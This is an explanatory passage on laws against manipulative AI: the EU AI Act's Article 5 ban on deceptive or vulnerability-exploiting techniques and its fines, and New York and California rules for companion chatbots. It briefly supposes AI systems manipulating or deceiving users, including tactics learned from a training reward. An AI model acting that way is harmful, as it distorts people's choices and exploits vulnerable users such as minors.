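Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmfully exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, and according to the Act's recitals the provider need not have intended the harm, so a tactic learned from a reward could fall under it. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking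 to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention protocol. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither state law restricts the reward a developer may use in training, and other states have their own rules.
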